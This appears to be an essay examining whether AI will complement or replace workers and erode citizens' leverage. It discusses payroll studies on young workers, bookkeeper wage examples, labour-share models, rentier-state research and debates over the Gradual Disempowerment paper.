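If AI were already replacing people on a large scale, the job losses should appear in payroll records. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) examined ADP payroll records for millions of American workers up to June 2026. It compared employment by age across occupations with different exposure to AI, meaning roughly how much of the work AI could do. It found no sign of widespread job losses across the economy. But employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in exposed occupations was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment of young people in less exposed ones. Experienced workers showed no comparable gap.

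The 19% is relative to employment of young people in less exposed jobs. If that employment had grown from 100 to 110, a 19% gap would put the exposed group at about 89. If it had stayed at 100, the same gap would put the exposed group at 81. We can't tell from the gap alone how many people lost a job, and firms can produce it just by hiring fewer beginners.

In an earlier version of the paper, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025) put the gap at 16%. They found the losses mainly in occupations where AI automates work rather than assisting with it, as one would expect if AI were the cause. Firms had also adjusted employment more than pay, so one would have learned little from the wages of young people who still had jobs.

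Fortune (2026) reports that critics disputed the finding as soon as the first version appeared. One reason for doubt is that other studies in the United States and Britain found similar effects on young workers beginning in 2022, according to SIEPR, Stanford's institute for economic policy research. ChatGPT came out only at the end of that year, and interest rates were rising, which also discourages hiring. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues allowed for shocks to individual firms, got similar results when they excluded technology companies, and have seen the gap widen ever since. A rise in interest rates in 2022 is a poor explanation for a gap that was still growing in 2026.

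Evidence from other countries is mixed. The Banque de France reported in October 2026 that permanent hiring of young people had fallen more in exposed occupations since late 2022, with no discernible fall in total headcount, which resembles the American result. Statistics Canada found no broad evidence that AI had substantially cut hiring, and youth hiring in Canada also fell in jobs with little exposure. A general slump in youth hiring could explain the Canadian figures, but it explains the American gap less easily because the comparison with less exposed young people removes the effect of any slump that hit both groups equally.

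None of these studies can distinguish firms that have already automated junior jobs from firms that are leaving them unfilled because AI might soon be good enough to do them, since the payroll records look the same. Kulveit and colleagues predicted the second behavior, which they call anticipatory disinvestment.

### The bookkeeper's trainee

AI can complement senior staff and substitute for junior staff in the same office, because seniors often work with what juniors produce. Suppose a bookkeeper employs a trainee at €20 an hour. Each client pays €100 a month and needs two hours of the trainee's time for receipts and one hour of the bookkeeper's for checking and advice. After the trainee's €40, the bookkeeper's hour brings in €60. If software then does the receipts for €4 per client, her hour brings in €96, and the trainee's work is worth €2 an hour because the software does two hours of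 it for €4. If other bookkeepers buy the software too, fees will fall and clients will get part of the gain, but the trainee's position will not improve.

The trainee was also learning to be a bookkeeper. Her work on receipts used to cover the cost of training her. Without that work, training is purely an expense for her employer, and a competitor may benefit from it by hiring her away. If most firms therefore stop training, experienced bookkeepers will become scarcer and may earn more for years. A survey of their pay would seem to support the complementarity objection even as the number of people able to do the work shrank.

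For now, many of the remaining workers are becoming supervisors. In April 2026, the MIT Working Group on Generative AI and the Work of the Future described this shift in a report on more than 20 companies. Case studies show how jobs change inside a firm, which payroll records miss, but they can't show how common the change is. Companies that let researchers in may also be unusually careful about their staff.

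Supervision is a secure role only if the supervisor can catch mistakes. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argued in August 2026 that supervising AI may erode the skill it requires. In 1983, the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the same problem in factories. An operator who mostly watches a machine gets little practice, but has to take over when something unusual happens, which is when the job is hardest. Someone who has never run an experiment on language models might well have accepted GPT-6 Astra's "finding" about the empty answers.

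A 2025 study of four Polish clinics offers some direct evidence. It looked at colonoscopies that experienced doctors did without AI, before and after the clinics began using AI to help spot growths. The share in which doctors found at least one precancerous growth fell from 28.4% to 22.4%. The study was not an experiment, so a change in patients or workload could account for part of the fall. If the effect is real, it threatens the second premise in a way that the economic models leave out, because people can add less to the AI's work as their own skills decline, not only as the AI improves. Employers can prevent some of this by making staff practise without AI, as airlines do with pilots, but they have to pay for hours that produce nothing they can sell.

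### Signs of a change from complement to substitute

Rising pay is a poor sign that a job is safe, since the worker in the O-ring model earns the most shortly before the last machine becomes good enough. A more useful sign is whether the results improve on average when a person overrules the AI. As long as they do, the team is worth more than the AI alone. Once they don't, the employer is paying for a step that makes the product worse, even if the person still finds a real mistake now and then. A firm can measure this by keeping the AI's original answers and comparing them later with the corrected ones.

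A firm may also have its bookkeepers check every fiftieth entry for mistakes, instead of reading every entry as part of producing the accounts. It needs fewer people for that, unless it takes on many more clients. Sometimes a person stays only because the law requires a signature. That job may last for decades, but businesses can end it by lobbying successfully to change the law.

Customers may notice the change before employers do. For the bookkeeper, the change has happened once shop owners buy the software themselves and call her only when something goes wrong.

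American payroll data up to June 2026 show a gap in hiring among people in their early twenties but not among experienced workers in the same occupations, as we would expect if AI were replacing trainees and helping experienced workers. If national statistics came to show a similar gap among workers in their thirties and forties, with no such fall in less exposed jobs, that would suggest AI had started to replace experienced workers too. This warning would come late, because firms can stop hiring experienced people long before they dismiss the ones they have.

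## Whether higher pay brings more power

A worker who threatens to leave can bargain for about as much as her departure would cost the employer, and that cost can fall even as her work becomes more valuable.

Suppose an accounting firm could hire a competent bookkeeper for €36,000 a year, plus €12,000 in recruitment, training and lost work. The firm would pay its current bookkeeper up to €48,000 for the coming year to keep her. She would stay for anything above €36,000, which is what other firms pay. If they split the difference, she gets €42,000. The firm then buys an AI assistant that doubles what any bookkeeper brings in. The assistant also teaches newcomers the job, which cuts the €12,000 cost of replacing her by half.

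| | Before AI | With AI | With AI, if other firms also pay more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fees she brings in | €60,000 | €120,000 | €120,000 |
| Pay at other firms | €36,000 | €36,000 | €45,000 |
| Cost of replacing her | €12,000 | €6,000 | €6,000 |
| Agreed pay | €42,000 | €39,000 | €48,000 |
| Premium over other firms | €6,000 | €3,000 | €3,000 |

In the middle column, her output has doubled and her pay has fallen. The last column shows the optimists' case, where firms compete for bookkeepers and everyone's pay rises. She is better off there than before AI, but her gain depends entirely on other firms still needing bookkeepers. The amount she can win from her own employer by being hard to replace has still halved.

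A strike is different, because a firm cannot quickly replace all its bookkeepers. Leaving aside the wages it saves, the firm used to lose €5,000 in fees for each bookkeeper who stopped work for a month, and it now loses €10,000. Complementarity has made the strike more powerful. But if the software can do four fifths of the work unattended, the firm loses only €2,000. Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose leverage in this way.

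### Automation aimed at well-paid jobs

Workers who do win a premium give their employer a reason to automate. Say a machine operator earns €27 an hour and could earn €20 elsewhere, and a machine can do the work for €24 an hour. The employer saves €3 an hour by automating, and the operator loses €7. The employer would have kept her at €20 an hour, because the machine would have cost more.

In *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, Acemoglu and Restrepo (2024) looked for this pattern in American data from 1980 to 2016. They estimate that automation pushed workers out of jobs that paid, on average, about 35% more than their next-best option. Among similar workers, the largest losses were between the 70th and 95th percentiles of pay, where one would expect such premiums. The lost premiums account for about a fifth of the relative wage decline in the groups most exposed to automation.

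Nobody can observe a worker's next-best option directly, so the estimates rely on indirect signs, such as how much people lose when they are laid off and how rarely they quit. The period studied also ends before today's AI. But the mechanism only requires an employer who compares costs. A union that anticipated the machine could save the operator's job by accepting €23 an hour, but she would lose more than half of her premium.

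In *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers* (2024), Bivens and Zipperer of the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, argue that American workers lost bargaining power after 1979 because unions declined, the minimum wage lost value and policymakers tolerated high unemployment. Their best evidence comes from the late 1990s, when the internet was spreading and productivity was growing fast, yet most workers' pay grew well because unemployment was very low.

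The two accounts are compatible, since many of the premiums that Acemoglu and Restrepo study come from unions, licences and regulations. But low unemployment helps workers because employers struggle to find anyone else, and AI that could do the whole job would give employers an alternative. Labour institutions can therefore determine who gets the gains while firms still need people to work with AI. They could do much less once AI can do every task, because a minimum wage cannot make a firm hire anyone. Bivens and Zipperer concede that AI might differ from earlier technology, but in March 2024 they saw no evidence that it did.

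### Higher wages and a smaller share

Across a whole economy, wages can rise while the labour share falls. Yango (2026), in *Automation and Aging in General Equilibrium*, works out when this happens, in a model where firms use labour, AI and physical capital such as buildings. Two numbers decide it:

- α is the share of physical capital in production, about a third.
- σ, the elasticity of substitution, measures how readily firms swap AI for labour. If AI becomes 1% cheaper relative to labour, firms raise their ratio of AI to labour by σ%.

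More AI raises wages if σ is below 1/α, and it lowers the labour share if σ is above 1. With α at 0.33, 1/α is about 3, so wages rise while the labour share falls when σ is between 1 and about 3.

The reason is that AI raises output per worker but also takes over part of what workers contributed. If *s* is AI's share of the income that labour and AI earn together, 1% more AI changes the wage by

(1 − α)*s* − (1 − 1/σ)*s* percent.

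The first term is the gain in output and the second is the loss from displacement. In Yango's main example, σ is 2 and *s* is 0.206. Ten percent more AI then raises output by 1.38%, but displacement offsets 1.03 points of that gain, so the wage rises by 0.35%. The labour share falls from 53% to about 52.5%. If σ were 5, the second term would be larger than the first and wages would fall.

Yango treats a σ above 3 as implausible, but bases that judgement on estimates for capital in general, which run from about 0.4 to 1.3. Direct estimates for AI are scarce. The model also keeps σ fixed, whereas AI becomes a closer substitute for a worker as it learns more of the job.

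Pay has risen before while labour's share of income fell. In *Resolving the automation paradox*, Autor and Kausik (2026) estimate that the decline in the American labour share produced about 16% of real wage growth between 1954 and 2019. Their calculation assumes competitive markets. If the share fell because firms gained market power, they would expect the decline to pull wages down.

The American labour share began to fall well before today's AI. Autor and Kausik cite official data showing that it fell from 67.8% in 1987 to 58.4% in 2019. The steady 60% that Kulveit and colleagues report comes from a different series, so a new figure from one cannot be compared with an old figure from the other.

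### What a government needs from its citizens

Kulveit and colleagues argue that citizens have influence partly because governments need their taxes, their service in the security forces and their work in administration. Complementarity best protects the influence that comes from taxes, because revenue from taxing wages rises when wages do. But wages can still become a smaller share of total revenue. If the labour share fell from 60% to 40% and the government taxed all income at one rate, wages would supply 40% of its revenue instead of 60%. No government could ignore a general strike that threatened 40% of its revenue, but it might ignore one that threatened 5%.

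Soldiers and police limit a government's power because they can refuse orders, or stand aside while others overthrow it. AI surveillance and autonomous weapons could weaken that limit even without replacing every soldier. Suppose AI lets one drone operator do the work of ten soldiers, so an army shrinks from 100,000 people to 10,000. Each operator is more valuable and can ask for more money, but the government needs the loyalty of only a tenth as many people and can choose them more carefully. In this case, AI complements the remaining soldiers while reducing the public's leverage over the state.

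The same could happen in administration. Officials use judgement when they apply the law, and some refuse to carry out what they think is wrong. AI systems would cost less, work around the clock and, if the government controlled them successfully, never oppose it on principle. A well-paid bookkeeper can influence this only through her vote and her taxes.

David Duvenaud, who co-wrote the Gradual Disempowerment paper, told Rob Wiblin in August 2025 that Western states have treated people well because they needed them. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. But people who need workers can also coerce them. Labour became scarce across Europe after the Black Death, and serfdom declined in England, but landlords in much of eastern Europe later tightened it, as the historian Robert Brenner pointed out in 1976. The outcome depends on whether workers can leave or organise, which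 is a problem for the complementarity objection as well as for Duvenaud's claim.

### Oil money and democracy

Kulveit and colleagues use rentier states, which get most of their income from sources such as oil, to show what happens when a government stops needing its citizens' taxes. Such a government can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite, and citizens who pay no tax take less part in politics.

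Political scientists disagree about whether oil has this effect. Many oil states are autocracies, but they might have been autocracies without oil. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo (2011), in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?*, therefore followed individual countries over time, in some cases back to the nineteenth century. They found that countries did not generally become less democratic as they relied more on oil and minerals. In some of their tests, greater reliance was associated with more democracy.

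Jørgen Juel Andersen and Michael Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long record mixes two periods. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Governments then took control of the industry and could fund themselves from the proceeds. When Andersen and Ross allowed the effect of oil to differ between the two periods, they found in Haber and Menaldo's own data that oil had made transitions to democracy less likely since the 1970s.

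The reply is persuasive because it explains the earlier result. It also suggests that much depends on who receives the profits from AI. If private companies keep them, governments will still need to tax somebody, and the companies may gain the leverage that citizens lose. If the state takes most of them, the comparison with oil since the 1970s is closer.

Even then, the evidence is mainly about autocracies that stay autocratic, and much less about whether an established democracy would break down. Norway was a democracy before it found oil, and Autor and Kausik cite it as a counterexample because it puts its oil profits into a fund that plausibly benefits most citizens. But Norway still needs people to work, pay taxes and run the state. AI could remove all of those needs, which has never happened in an oil state.

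### Who owns the machines

People who earn nothing from work may still own capital. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, Tom Davidson argues that if AI does all the work and earns no wages, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human, and AI advisers could invest it for them. If AIs did earn wages, competition from new copies would push those wages down to the cost of the computing power, and governments could tax whatever was left. Davidson accepts that most people might lose out, since few of them own much capital. But he expects a few people to end up with power, and he does not see why the leaders of the main governments and AI companies would let themselves lose it too.

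Kulveit and colleagues counter this kind of confidence by citing Beren Millidge's essay *Capital Ownership Will Not Prevent Human Disempowerment* (2024). Millidge points out that a landed aristocracy owned almost all the capital before the Industrial Revolution but later lost its dominance. An owner's share of the economy can shrink even while her wealth grows. If she owns 1% of an economy that grows by 20% a year, and her wealth grows by 5% a year, then after ten years she is over 60% richer but owns only about 0.26% of the economy.

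But the aristocrats lost their position to other people. Their loss shows that ownership can fail to protect a particular class, which fits Davidson's prediction at least as well as the paper's. To disempower everyone, AI systems would have to replace the entrepreneurs and keep or direct their own earnings. Duvenaud admitted to Wiblin that he had no "slam-dunk story" for why humans wouldn't keep collecting some small income from their property.

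Kulveit replies, in the comments under Davidson's post, that an owner's control may become nominal. Britain's tax authority still collects revenue in the name of a king who has almost no say in how it is spent. Another commenter objected that kings lost their power through revolutions and the threat of more, so the example looks more like a violent takeover than a gradual one. The paper's defenders have a better argument about wages, which is that labour income is a form of insurance that share ownership does not replace. Someone who can work can recover from losing her savings, while someone who lives entirely on investments depends on the state to protect those investments.

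Concentration is the better supported of the two outcomes. Rich people save more of their income and earn higher returns on their savings, partly because large funds can hire better managers, as Trammell notes in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. Whether a few people stay in charge or nobody does matters a great deal to the question of whether humanity keeps control, but much less to a bookkeeper who owns no shares.

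### Organised resistance

People may also fight to keep their influence. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, argues that the Gradual Disempowerment paper describes a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. On this reading, every feedback loop in the paper makes matters worse and none leads people to organise in response. Jedlička's examples of resistance include the Luddites, English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the American screenwriters who went on strike in 2023 partly over AI. Many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, which may make them better at organising than earlier groups.

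"Gradual Disempowerment" comes closest to answering this in its section on how the economy, culture and the state affect one another. Resistance usually works by using one of these to restrain another, as when voters demand a law against replacing workers. Companies can lobby against the law through the same channels, and Kulveit and colleagues think the companies will have more money to spend. A country that holds back AI may also fall behind one that doesn't. For these reasons, Kulveit and colleagues expect limits on AI to be mostly stopgaps.

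That explains why resistance would be difficult, but doesn't show that it would fail. Tobacco companies lobbied for decades, as the paper mentions, but many governments eventually restricted smoking. Jedlička's examples suggest that timing matters more. The Luddites lost to employers who could carry on with machines and other workers, while the screenwriters stopped work when studios still needed them and won limits on the use of AI.

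### Making a temporary advantage last

If workers' bargaining power will not last, they have a reason to seek gains that outlast it. The screenwriters' contract ran only until May 2026, so they had to negotiate again within three years. Laws tend to last longer than such contracts. Jedlička describes how early decisions can bind an industry for generations, as when Parliament settled the width of British railway tracks in 1846.

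Political rights can also outlast the need that helped to create them. Kulveit and colleagues argue that states extended rights partly because they needed motivated soldiers. The United States stopped drafting soldiers in 1973, and its citizens kept the vote. But the government still needed their taxes and labour, so the example shows only that rights can survive the loss of one kind of dependence.

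Workers would find it hard to build up ownership by saving extra pay. Suppose a worker invests €5,000 of extra pay every year for 15 years, the middle of Krier's range. At a 5% return she would have about €108,000, yielding €5,400 a year, or about an eighth of the bookkeeper's original salary. At 15% she would have about €238,000, yielding almost €36,000 a year. Saving can therefore replace a wage only if workers can invest in the companies that gain most from AI. One of the paper's defenders pointed out under Davidson's post that most Americans and Canadians could not legally buy into OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI.

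Workers could instead bargain for shares directly. A wage premium gives an employer more reason to automate a job, but shares that workers keep after they leave do not, because the employer saves nothing on those shares by replacing the workers.

Davidson suggests a version for everybody, in which a government would tax AI, give each citizen a sum of money, require them to invest it and let them spend only the returns. After the first payment, nobody's income would depend on a new vote each year. It would still depend on courts and governments respecting the property of people they no longer needed, so citizens would want the fund in place well before they stopped being needed.

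The workers who could press for such a scheme may not be the ones who need it. So far, experienced employees, not beginners, have had the leverage, and they may prefer to use it to seek higher pay for themselves.
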